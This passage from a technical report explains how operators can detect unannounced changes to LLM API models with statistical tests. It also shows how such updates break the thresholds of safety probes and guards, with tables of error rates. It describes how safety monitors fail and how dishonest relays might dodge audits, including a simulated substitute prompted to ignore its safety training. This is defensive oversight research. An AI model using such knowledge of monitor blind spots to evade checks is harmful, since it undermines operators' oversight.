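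These reasons are weaker when a customer asks about a change that has already happened. A vendor could often confirm the date and the affected component without revealing anything useful to an attacker. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports contacting several companies about suspected changes in mid-2025. Lambda and Nebius replied that they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply.

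### What an operator can do

Most of the following steps cost little, and an operator can take them without the vendor's help:

- Request the most specific model name available, and confirm in the documentation that it is fixed. Keep preview and "latest" names out of production.
- Store the requested name, the returned name, any fingerprint, the host and the time with every response. Record the version of the operator's own system prompt too, since changing that can also disturb the corrector.
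- Raise an alarm when the returned name differs from the expected one.
- Send vendor notices to a shared mailbox that several people read, and check the changelog, status page and deprecations page on a schedule. OpenAI also provides a shutdown date that software can read automatically.
- Count back from each retirement date to set a deadline for starting work on the replacement.

None of this reveals a change that the vendor doesn't announce or mark in the model's identifiers. The operator has to test the model's behaviour statistically to detect one.

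A contract can cover some of what the law leaves out. The operator can first ask for notice of changes to the whole served system, with each part named: weights, numerical precision, system prompts, filters, routing and sampling. For planned changes, the notice period should be at least as long as the operator needs to recalibrate. For emergency changes, the operator can ask the vendor to report, within a day or so, when the change happened and which part it affected.

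A period in which both versions are available comes next. Canada's weather service gave itself six weeks before its switch in 2001. An operator may need less time, because replay is quick and only the labelling is slow. The operator should also ask whether it can return to the old version if the corrector fails. OpenAI already sells some customers dedicated capacity that extends access beyond a model's shutdown date.

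The contract should explicitly allow the customer to test the model with harmful prompts, store the responses and use them to train a corrector. Six of the nine vendors in Abraham and Bucknall's sample have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way. Cohere bans use of its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes", while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses about competing products. These clauses are probably not meant to stop customers from checking their own safety layers, but replaying thousands of harmful prompts could look like an attack or a rival's evaluation.

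A small operator may have to accept the vendor's standard terms. If it needs more control than those terms allow, it can run an open model itself or use a host that identifies exact versions, and then decide when to update.

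## Detecting an unannounced change

An operator can look for silent updates in the model's behaviour. It sends a fixed set of prompts to the model, sends the same prompts again later with the same settings, and compares the two samples of responses. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x on the earlier date, and Q(y | x) the same probability on the later date. The operator tests the hypothesis that nothing has changed:

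P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every prompt x in the set

A test computes one number from the two samples, the test statistic, which tends to be larger when the samples differ more. The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least as large as the one observed if the model hasn't changed. If the operator raises an alarm whenever the p-value is below 1%, about 1% of tests on an unchanged model will produce a false alarm. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real change.

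The prompts have to stay fixed because users' requests also change over time. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists changes in the prompts, the model, its tools and its refusal policies as possible causes of drift. Comparing live traffic from two weeks would mix these causes together.

### Why identical requests get different answers

A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a raw score z. It then picks token i with probability

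e^(z_i/T) / (e^(z_1/T) + e^(z_2/T) + …)

where T is a setting called the temperature. If only two tokens are in contention and their scores differ by 1, the model picks the better one 73% of the time at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0 it always picks the token with the highest score.

Even at temperature 0, responses vary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to the way servers group requests. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many customers' requests in one batch, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, can change the order of the additions. The model's scores for the next token then shift slightly, so a different token may score highest, and the rest of the response follows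 from that token. When Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0, it got 80 different responses. After it rewrote the operations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 were identical.

Vendors also run the same model on different kinds of hardware, which can round differently. An operator that checked for exact equality would therefore find false changes all the time, so the comparison has to be statistical.

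### Repeated benchmarks

The simplest method is to rerun the same benchmark and compare scores. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou did this with the March and June snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 was much less accurate in June at identifying whether a number was prime, and many people took this as proof that the model had lost ability.

AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* showed that this reading was wrong. All 500 numbers in the test were prime. The March version called almost every number prime and the June version called almost every number composite, so the result reversed on 500 numbers that were not prime. Both versions usually skipped the calculation. The June version also scored lower on code because it added text around the program, and the study checked only whether the whole output would run. Zou himself told Scientific American,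 in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it is very hard to say whether the models were getting better or worse in general.

OpenAI had openly labelled these snapshots as different versions, so the study did not uncover a silent update. But a change in behaviour matters to an operator even if the model's abilities are the same.

Benchmarks are an expensive way to detect unannounced changes. They score each response only as right or wrong, which discards most of the information in it, so they need many questions. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* mentions a project that ran a benchmark on five models four times a day. The project cost $5 a day and stopped after 40 days.

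### Comparing whole responses

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the responses themselves. They measure the similarity of two responses to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both have the same token. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is

(average similarity of two old responses) + (average similarity of two new responses) − 2 × (average similarity of an old and a new response)

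Suppose two old responses of 50 tokens match at 20 positions on average, and so do two new ones. If the model hasn't changed, an old and a new response should also match at about 20 positions, so the statistic should be close to 20 + 20 − 2 × 20 = 0. If an old and a new response match at only 14 positions, the statistic is 20 + 20 − 2 × 14 = 12.

To find out whether a statistic of 12 is unusually large, the operator can use a permutation test. It pools the old and new responses to each prompt, shuffles them into two random groups and recalculates the statistic. If 5 of 1,000 shuffles give 12 or more, the p-value is 0.5%.

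Gao and colleagues tested this on five open models, using 25 prompts that asked the model to continue a Wikipedia passage. With ten responses per prompt and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that had been compressed or given a hidden text watermark. It was much weaker against the mildest form of compression. When they replaced one model with another, the test almost always detected the swap, except between some members of the Llama family, where power was about 75%.

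"Model Equality Testing" compared responses from 31 commercial endpoints (each one model as served by one provider) with responses from the Llama weights that Meta had published. In the summer of 2024, 11 of the 31 endpoints gave significantly different responses, and each audit cost less than $1. The same test works if the reference sample comes from the same endpoint at an earlier date.

When responses are matched by position, one character added at the start by the new version shifts everything after it by one place, so the responses no longer line up. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, found such a case on Hugging Face's service, which left out a space at the start of each response from a Mistral model. The kernel test flagged the endpoint every time, but only 21% of the time once they restored the space.

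### Tracking log probabilities

Some APIs return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the token the model picked. If a token's probability falls from 60% to 50%, it takes hundreds of responses to detect the change from the text alone, but only a few requests with log probabilities.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* uses the prompt "x" and asks for one token in reply. Let a_i be the average log probability of token i over the earlier requests and b_i its average over the later ones. With n tokens in all, the statistic is

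S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |a_n − b_n|) / n

An API usually returns only the top 5 to 20 tokens. If a token is missing from one reply, the method gives it the lowest value in that reply.

Here is a small invented case with two tokens and three requests on each date:

| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier requests | −0.48, −0.50, −0.52 | −1.18, −1.20, −1.22 |
| Later requests | −0.68, −0.70, −0.72 | −0.88, −0.90, −0.92 |
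| Difference between averages | 0.20 | 0.30 |

So S = (0.20 + 0.30)/2 = 0.25. There are 20 ways to split six requests into an earlier and a later group of three. Only the real split and the same split with the groups swapped give a value as large as 0.25, so the p-value is 2/20, or 10%. With three requests per date, the p-value can never be lower than 10%, however large the change. With ten per date, there are 184,756 splits, and the p-value can fall to about 0.001%.

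### The TinyChange benchmark

The same paper introduces TinyChange, a benchmark for comparing methods on small changes. It contains 58 altered variants of each of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, 290 variants in total. The alterations are extra training, removing some weights and adding random noise, each at several strengths. Each method has to distinguish a variant from the original using ten samples per prompt. AUROC here is the chance that the statistic is larger when the model has changed than when it has not.

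| Method | AUROC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from the MMLU benchmark | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices. Judging by the token counts in the paper, they appear to cover one request per prompt per hour, so collecting the ten new samples for a test takes ten hours. An operator that wanted ten new samples every hour would still pay only about $1.40 a year for log-probability tracking.

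Log-probability tracking was the most sensitive method, reaching an AUROC of 0.9 when only 0.1% of the weights were missing. To reach the same score, the algebra questions needed about 6% of the weights to be missing, and equality testing needed half. All three methods did poorly at detecting LoRA, a form of extra training that changes the weights very little.

The same researchers designed both the benchmark and the winning method. Commercial models are also far larger than 8 billion parameters. AUROC isn't tied to a particular threshold, so it doesn't give a false-alarm rate.

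A bigger obstacle is access to log probabilities, which only 164 of 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter (23%) returned in 2025. Access can also become more expensive. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output per request from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

### How often 189 endpoints changed

The same researchers tracked 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes. An endpoint-year in the table is one endpoint tracked for a year, or several tracked for shorter periods that add up to a year.

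| Provider | Changes per endpoint per year | Suspected changes | Endpoint-years | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 2.2 | 9 | 4.1 | 14 |
| Lambda | 1.9 | 6 | 3.2 | 18 |
| Azure | 1.3 | 2 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Crusoe | 1.0 | 1 | 1.1 | 4 |
| Nebius | 0.9 | 7 | 8.2 | 36 |
| Chutes | 0.8 | 11 | 13.0 | 71 |
| xAI | 0.4 | 1 | 2.8 | 14 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 6.9 | 19 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 8 |
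| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| All | 0.86 | 37 | 42.8 | 189 |

On average, an endpoint changed about once every 14 months. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might have expected to be more stable because the weights are public.

Many of these rates are very uncertain. DeepSeek's zero comes from about a month of data on one endpoint and means almost nothing. OpenAI's zero is more informative, because the study should have found about six changes if OpenAI's endpoints had changed at the average rate. But a true rate of 0.43 changes per endpoint per year would still produce none in 6.9 endpoint-years about 5% of the time.

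The researchers could not confirm the changes, so they set a strict rule. They compared each day's 24 requests with the previous day's and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Smaller changes would have gone unreported, so the rate for changes of all sizes is probably higher than 0.86 a year.

### Prompts on the border between two answers

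*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) presents a method that gets similar sensitivity from the output text alone. It searches for prompts, called border inputs, for which the model gives two candidates for the first token almost equal scores.

When a prompt's top two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny change in those scores can greatly change how often the model picks each token at a low temperature. Suppose the scores are equal, so the model picks each token half the time, and an update raises one score by 0.02. At a temperature of 1, that token's share rises from 50% to 50.5%. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 88%. For an ordinary prompt, where the scores might differ by 2, the model would pick the same token practically every time at that lower temperature, before and after the update, so a test would not detect the change.

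The method, B3IT, has two stages:

- Search. The operator sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that produce more than one first token. It then sends each of these prompts 50 times to measure how often each token appears.
- Monitoring. At regular intervals, it sends five border inputs three times each and compares the new token frequencies with the stored ones.

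Using several prompts is important. If the model picks each of two tokens half the time, three requests will all return the same token in a quarter of cases, even when nothing has changed. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is only about one in a thousand. After a real change, it is common, because one token usually becomes much more likely than the other.

On an extended version of the TinyChange benchmark with nine models, B3IT had an AUROC of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly tests. At the same cost, a temperature-0 version of model equality testing had an AUROC of 0.61, and raising that to 0.88 cost $67 a year.

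Chauvin and colleagues searched 131 commercial endpoints and found border inputs on 78% of them. In an earlier trial, they monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's changelog confirms one of these, a redirect on 29 January from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion. Eight changes across 53 endpoints in 23 days is about 2.4 per endpoint per year, a higher rate than in the log-probability study. But this trial covered mostly cheap endpoints and used a different rule for counting changes, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

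B3IT requires control over the temperature and access to the first output token. It failed on two Amazon endpoints that hide the model's reasoning, because the first visible token comes only after a long stretch of hidden text. The same problem could prevent its use on many current reasoning models. After each change, the operator may also have to search for new border inputs, since the old ones may no longer produce near-ties.

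### Comparing the vendor's model with a local copy

If the upstream model has open weights, the operator can run its own copy and check whether the vendor's version behaves in the same way. Zhu and colleagues' rank-based test does this with ordinary user prompts:

1. Send 100 prompts to the vendor, once each, and generate 100 responses to each prompt with the local copy.
2. Score every response. For each token, the local model gives its position in the list of likely next tokens, with the likeliest in first place. The score is the average logarithm of these positions, so unusual wording gets a higher score.
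3. Find where the vendor's response ranks among the 100 local ones. If its score is higher than 73 of them, its rank is 0.73.
4. Check whether the 100 ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be if the models are the same. If the vendor's model picks unlikely words too often, the ranks bunch near 1.

Because the prompts look like normal traffic, a dishonest vendor can't easily recognise the test and send it to the genuine model. Zhu and colleagues also simulated vendors that replaced only some of the responses. Averaged over replacement shares from 0 to 100%, the test's power was 86% to 90% when the substitute had a hidden prompt telling it to ignore its safety training, 39% to 64% when it was compressed to 4 bits per weight, and 13% or less when it was compressed to 8 bits. The kernel test did little better at 8 bits.

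*DiFR* (2025) describes a stricter check in which both sides use the same random seed, so sampling no longer causes differences. None of these checks helps when the upstream model is closed, because the operator has no local copy to compare with.

### Asking the model to pick a number

Most of the evidence so far comes from small or older models. In October 2026, Miao, Huang and colleagues tested 16 current models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* They wanted to detect when relays, companies that resell access to other vendors' models, secretly substitute a cheaper one.

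In their method, an auditor asks the model to choose from a short list, such as numbers, letters or colours. Models choose some answers more often than others, and these preferences differ from one model to the next. The auditor sends five such prompts 1,000 times each to a trusted endpoint and records how often it gives each answer. To audit the relay, the auditor then sends it each prompt 50 times.

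For each prompt, a chi-squared test compares the two sets of counts. The statistic is the sum of (observed − expected)² / expected over each possible answer at both endpoints, where the expected counts assume that both endpoints give each answer with the same probability. Suppose 600 of the trusted model's 1,000 responses are the number 7, compared with 15 of the relay's 50. Chi-squared is then 17.7 and the p-value is about 0.003%.

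The method then combines the five p-values into one using the average of tan(π(0.5 − p)). A single very small p-value can dominate this average, so a change that shows up on only one prompt can still be detected. For example, if one prompt has a p-value of 0.01% and the other four have 50%, the combined p-value is 0.05%.

Each of the 240 possible substitutions, including some between successive versions such as GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna, gave an average p-value below 0.5%. An audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models whose costs the researchers calculated, or about $1 to $18 a year if run daily. To detect updates, an operator would use stored counts from its own endpoint on an earlier date as the reference, instead of counts from a separate trusted endpoint.

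The study tested whole-model swaps, so it doesn't show how well the method detects a small update within one version. It also tested changes in settings, which often caused models to fail the audit. After minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt or a shorter limit on output, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of audits, but the other three models failed often. When asked for a particular answer style or format, DeepSeek's Flash model passed at most 1%. An operator should therefore keep its own system prompt and settings the same in every test, or it may mistake its own changes for the vendor's.

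### Hourly tests and false alarms

An operator that runs a test every hour runs 8,760 a year. If each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the operator would get about 88 false alarms a year even if the model never changed. With roughly one real change a year, as in the study of 189 endpoints, only about one alarm in 90 would be genuine, and people would soon stop reading them.

One remedy is to collect a confirmation sample of fresh responses after each alarm, test again, and act only if both tests agree. If the two tests are independent, this reduces 88 false alarms a year to 0.88. It requires little extra sampling, because the second test runs only after an alarm, and it hardly delays detection. If each test has a power of 80%, both detect a real change 64% of the time, and if they miss a lasting change, the operator can test for it again an hour later.

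The tests may not be independent, however. If heavy load on the vendor's servers caused the first alarm, an immediate repeat will probably give the same result, so it is better to wait several hours. Waiting does not fix the problem caused by a small reference sample. If the stored responses happen to be unusual, every later comparison, including the confirmation, is more likely to raise an alarm. The reference sample should therefore be much larger than the sample for each test, as in the relay audit, which stored 1,000 responses per prompt and collected only 50 each time.

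Frequent checks cause even more false alarms when the operator repeats an ordinary test after every new observation. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) did this with a common test at the 5% level and a window of recent results. The test raised a false alarm on 75% of data streams in which nothing changed. In another experiment, where a change did occur, 16 of 60 detections came before it.

Li uses a sequential test instead, which stays valid however often someone looks at it. It works like a series of bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. The operator starts with an imaginary stake of 1. After each test, it multiplies the stake by a factor whose average is 1 if the model is the same. For example, it could multiply by 10.5 when the p-value is below 5% and by 0.5 when it isn't:

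0.05 × 10.5 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 1

This is a fair game, so the stake shouldn't grow on average unless something has changed. If nothing has, Ville's inequality limits the chance of the stake ever reaching 100 to 1%, no matter how many tests the operator runs. If the first two p-values are both below 5%, the stake passes 100, since 10.5 × 10.5 is about 110.

In this simple form, the stake shrinks during quiet periods. After ten uneventful hours it is down to 0.001, and after a month no realistic run of evidence could bring it back to 100. Operators can prevent this by resetting the stake to 1 whenever it falls below 1. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes procedures of this kind, called e-detectors. The test then guarantees a minimum average time between false alarms. If the operator raises an alarm at a stake of 8,760, hourly tests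 will produce at most about one false alarm a year on average. If an update makes 80% of the p-values fall below 5%, detection takes about six hours.

The bet is fair only if each test has the stated false-alarm rate regardless of the earlier results. Testing a rolling 24-hour window every hour breaks this condition because consecutive tests share most of their data. Relying on a small reference sample also breaks it.

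Li built the test for a related problem. Many companies use a second language model to judge their product's output, and the judge's vendor can update that model too. A fall in scores may then come from a change in either model. To tell them apart, Li has the current judge repeatedly rescore a fixed set of human-labeled texts. The product can't affect these texts, so if their scores move, the judge has changed. This method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs. An operator that rents both its upstream model and its guard can use the same method to tell which one changed.

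### Harmless changes and blind spots

A very sensitive test also flags changes that don't matter to the corrector. Log-probability tracking and B3IT can often detect a single step of extra training, which is unlikely to affect how many harmful responses a model writes.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends 800 short requests to an endpoint every few hours, converts the responses into embeddings and combines the p-values with a sequential test. In December 2025 it flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail, and the company confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had switched hardware providers. At another host, DeepInfra, nearly every check of one model counted as a change, so an operator would learn little from another alarm. In controlled tests, the system detected a new model version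 or a compressed model at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

An alarm is therefore a reason to check the corrector's error rates, but not enough by itself to justify refitting it. An operator can also make the test less sensitive to irrelevant changes. Gao and colleagues point out that the choice of similarity measure determines which differences a test can find. If two responses count as similar when the corrector gives them the same verdict, the test will ignore changes in wording that don't affect the verdict. However, the test will need more samples, because a verdict contains less information than a whole response.

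A test that is sensitive to changes in the weights can still miss other changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* argues that most realistic changes alter the first token, and some evidence supports this. When Gao and colleagues gave a Llama model extra training on code, its continuations of Wikipedia passages also changed. But a change outside the weights can be much narrower. If the vendor adds a filter that stops conversations about explosives, the reply to "x" won't change. The operator therefore needs some prompts on each subject its corrector covers, including borderline and harmful ones, and must let the model answer them in full.

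Test prompts can also miss a change if only some requests are routed to the changed model. When Anthropic's servers misrouted 0.8% of requests in August 2025, 24 test requests in a day would have had an 18% chance of including at least one misrouted request, and a single odd reply would hardly have stood out. If the vendor routes by length or subject, a one-letter prompt may never reach the part of the system that changed. In simulations, Miao and colleagues estimated the share of requests sent to another model with a typical error of about 6 percentage points when the true share was half. They assumed the relay treated test prompts like any others.

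Tests on text can also miss changes in how a model uses tools, such as search or a payment system. *AgentProv* (2026) tests for these changes by offering the model a choice of tools and comparing how often it picks each one.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Sensitivity | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated benchmark | Output text | $332 a year | AUROC 0.878 | Changes that leave the same answers right and wrong |
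| Model equality testing | Output text | $146 a year | AUROC 0.670; detects most full swaps | Small changes to the weights |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | $0.14 a year | AUROC 0.915 | Changes that don't affect the first token of the reply to "x" |
| Border inputs (B3IT) | First output token and control of temperature | $2.20 a year | AUROC 0.9 on nine models | Models with hidden reasoning; changes limited to one topic |
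| Rank-based test | A local copy of the model | 100 requests and 10,000 local responses per test | High for hidden jailbreak prompts, low for 8-bit compression | Closed models |
| Finite-choice prompts | Output text | $0.003 to $0.048 per test | Detects swaps among 16 current models | Small updates not tested; changes limited to one topic |

The yearly costs assume hourly requests at GPT-4.1's prices, and B3IT's includes a complete test every hour.

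No method in the table covers everything, but some are cheap enough to combine. An operator could run log-probability tracking or B3IT every hour where the API allows it, and finite-choice prompts once a day where it doesn't. It could also test full responses on the corrector's own subjects every week and after every confirmed alarm. The weekly test is the only one of these likely to find a new filter, so it is probably the best choice for an operator that can afford only one.

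After confirming a change, the operator should record its estimated date, collect a new reference sample and keep the old one. If the vendor later withdraws the update, the operator can use the old sample to check whether the previous version has returned.

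## Measuring whether the corrector still holds its error rates

After confirming that the upstream model has changed, the operator has to remeasure the corrector's false-positive and miss rates at the current threshold.

### What 16 updates did to a fixed threshold

Shire and Kim's tests of probes provide the most direct evidence of how far these rates can move. Each probe averages a model's activations at one layer over the words of a prompt and turns the result into a score. Shire and Kim trained the probes on 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and set each threshold to flag 1% of a separate set of harmless prompts. They then measured the error rates on the same test prompts before and after replacing the model with its successor, without changing the probes or thresholds.

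The study covered 16 public updates and tested two of them on a second dataset, for a total of 18 cases. Most updates in the first group turned a base model, which continues text, into one that follows instructions. Those in the second group were mainly updates to models that already followed instructions.

The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine cases in the first group and two of the nine in the second. It fell by at least half in one case in the second group and changed by less than a factor of two in the remaining seven cases across both groups. The table shows five of the 18 cases.

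| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | Harmful prompts caught, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6%, 79.1% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3%, 68.1% | 0.920, 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0%, 57.0% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| Qwen2 7B to Qwen2.5 7B, both instruct | 1.0 | 74.3%, 69.7% | 0.979, 0.975 |
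| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8%, 36.5% | 0.978, 0.973 |

The first row shows the largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The factor of 17.4 is an average over 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts, so it differs from the ratio of those two figures.) AUROC changed by 0.0058 in that case and by no more in any other.

In all ten cases where false positives at least doubled, the probe also caught more harmful prompts, so the damage was over-blocking. The last row shows the dangerous case, in which the share of harmful prompts that the probe missed rose from 26% to 63% while AUROC fell by only 0.004.

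Over-blocking was especially bad for innocent questions that sound dangerous. Shire and Kim tested the probes on 250 such prompts from the XSTest dataset. At one layer of Mistral 7B, the share they flagged rose from 5.3% to 48.0% after the base model became an instruct model.

Shire and Kim also trained Mistral 7B v0.1 further themselves. After training on a general instruction dataset, the false-positive rate was at most 1.6 times its target at any layer. After training on a safety dataset called PKU-SafeRLHF, it reached 21 times the target at the worst layer, and 25 training steps were enough to cause this. They think safety training may move harmless prompts towards the side the probe treats as harmful. They did only one training run per dataset, but the result suggests that an operator should be particularly careful after an update the vendor describes as a safety improvement.

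Some of the 18 results are less certain than the totals suggest. In four of the ten cases where the rate doubled, the range across random splits included smaller increases. The two groups also differed in how the models processed the prompts, so the higher count in the first group may not be due to the kind of update. When Shire and Kim used the activations at the end of the prompt instead of an average over the user's words, no rate in the second group doubled. Hardware probably wasn't the cause, because moving one unchanged model to a different type of chip changed its false-positive rate by less than 0.3%.

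All the models were open and had at most 9 billion parameters. The probes used activations, which customers of a closed model can't see, and classified only prompts, whereas most guards also classify responses. The study therefore shows that an ordinary update can ruin a threshold, but not how often a vendor's update does this to a guard.

### Why the ranking survives when the threshold fails

Most of the updates acted on harmless prompts' scores roughly as if someone had shifted them all by the same amount and stretched or squeezed them around their average. If μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are those after it, an old score s becomes

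μ₁ + (s − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

This formula preserves the order of the scores. If harmful prompts' scores change in the same way, AUROC stays the same, even though the scores have moved relative to the fixed threshold.

Shire and Kim applied the formula to the old scores in 63 cases from the second group, counting several layers for each update. The formula reproduced the actual change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 cases, and a shift without stretching did so in 46. Both did less well in the 22 cases where the rate had moved noticeably. The formula succeeded in 17 of these and the shift alone in 9.

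A strict threshold is sensitive because it sits far out in the tail of the harmless scores, where a small shift changes the false-positive rate by a large proportion. If the scores follow a bell curve, a 1% threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. Raising the mean by 0.27 standard deviations then doubles the false-positive rate, and lowering it by 0.25 halves the rate. A 25% wider spread would triple the rate even if the mean stayed the same. With a 5% threshold, the mean has to rise by 0.36 standard deviations to double the rate. Consistent with this, the rate doubled in only five of the 18 cases when Shire and Kim repeated the tests with a 5% target.

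### What a test based on AUROC finds and misses

Duan (2026) had earlier used AUROC to measure how updates affect probes, in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* The benchmark covers probes for four tasks on two open models, with 12 kinds of update. It has 2,520 cases, counting each layer and each repeat of the probe's training separately. Duan called a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 a big drop, and treated a probe as unusable if its AUROC ended below 0.70.

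By these criteria, compression was mostly harmless. AUROC dropped by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of the 840 cases, and no probe became unusable. Drops this large occurred in 43% of cases after extra training with LoRA and in 54% when LoRA was applied to a compressed model. About 14% of the probes became unusable after either kind of training. The frequency of large drops also varied by task, from 8% of cases for probes that separate unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them to 57% for probes that look for personal information.

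None of Shire and Kim's 18 cases meets either criterion, including the one with a 15% false-positive rate. An operator relying on AUROC would have left all 11 faulty thresholds in place.

Updates can still damage the ranking. Bakker and Louizos report in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) that ordinary probes on a small Qwen model lost 8 to 10 points of AUROC after the model was trained to refuse. In Shire and Kim's own training experiments, the median loss was only about one point. The studies used different models, data and tasks, and Shire and Kim can't say which of these explains the gap.

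Duan also recorded a more useful figure, the share of positive cases a probe catches when its threshold is adjusted to give a 1% false-positive rate. For probes that look for high-stakes requests, the median AUROC fell by 0.014, but this share fell by 11.7 percentage points. For personal information, AUROC fell by 0.089 and the share by 6.7 points. These shares are imprecise because each test contained at most about 150 harmless prompts, so a 1% false-positive rate meant one or two prompts. Still, they suggest that AUROC is a poor guide even to how well a probe would work with a new threshold.

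### Estimating the false-positive rate from the mean and spread

Shire and Kim's estimated-rate check needs only stored harmless prompts and their scores before and after the update. It treats the scores as a bell curve and calculates how much of the curve lies above the threshold T on each date:

G = Φ̄((T − μ₁)/σ₁) / Φ̄((T − μ₀)/σ₀)

Here Φ̄(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies more than z standard deviations above its mean. G estimates the factor by which the false-positive rate has changed, and the check raises an alarm if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

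Suppose the harmless scores had a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 2 before the update, and the threshold is 0.65. The threshold was 4.65/2 = 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, which gave a false-positive rate of 1%. If the update raises the mean by half a standard deviation, to −3, the threshold is only 3.65/2 = 1.83 standard deviations above it. The estimated false-positive rate is then 3.4%, so G is 3.4 and the check raises an alarm. The same shift raised false positives from 998 to nearly 3,400 a day in the running example.

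The spread can matter as much as the mean. If the standard deviation also falls to 1.6, the threshold is 3.65/1.6 = 2.28 standard deviations above the new mean, so the estimated rate is 1.1% and the operator doesn't need to act. An operator who watched only the mean score would have raised a false alarm.

The table compares four checks on 156 cases from the first group of updates, again counting layers separately. On average, the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved in about 103 of them.

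| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, by Duan's criteria | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated-rate check | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of stored prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is sensitive to any difference between two sets of scores, including changes that don't affect the threshold. Counting worked about as well as estimating and doesn't assume a bell curve, so it is the natural choice when the operator has plenty of prompts. With only 1,000 prompts, a direct count of a 1% rate depends on about ten of them and has a margin of error of about 63% of the rate. The estimate uses all 1,000 scores, which would cut the margin to about 32% if the scores followed a bell curve exactly.

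A guard's scores usually pile up near 0 and 1, not in a bell curve, so to use the check, an operator can convert each score s to log(s/(1 − s)). For the guards described earlier, this is the difference between the raw values for "unsafe" and "safe". Shire and Kim tested the check only on probes, so the operator should compare its results with a direct count before relying on it.

### Replaying the reference set to a closed model

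A customer of a closed model can apply the same logic to a guard that reads responses:

1. Before any update, send the reference prompts to the current version. Store the responses with their scores and safety labels.
2. Repeat this once without waiting for an update, to learn how much the results vary by themselves.
3. After a change, send the same prompts to the new version with the same system prompt and settings.
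4. Score the new responses with the unchanged guard and threshold.
5. Compare the share flagged with the earlier share, then label the new responses to find out which flags are correct.

The second step matters because a model doesn't always give the same answer twice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that in the 2023 comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 snapshots, repeated runs of the same version gave different answers 2.8% to 7.0% of the time. An operator that rents the guard should also rescore the stored old responses to check that the guard hasn't changed.

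Labelling is harder here than in Shire and Kim's study, where the probes judged prompts that never changed. A replay uses the same prompt but produces a new response, so the old label may be wrong. Suppose the reference set contains 200 prompts that drew harmful responses from the old version. The new version refuses 100 of them and answers the other 100 harmfully. The guard catches 80 of the harmful responses and wrongly flags 20 of the refusals. Using the old labels, the operator would count 100 catches out of 200 and conclude that the guard now misses half of all harmful responses. The guard still catches 80% of them, and the problem is the 20 new false positives.

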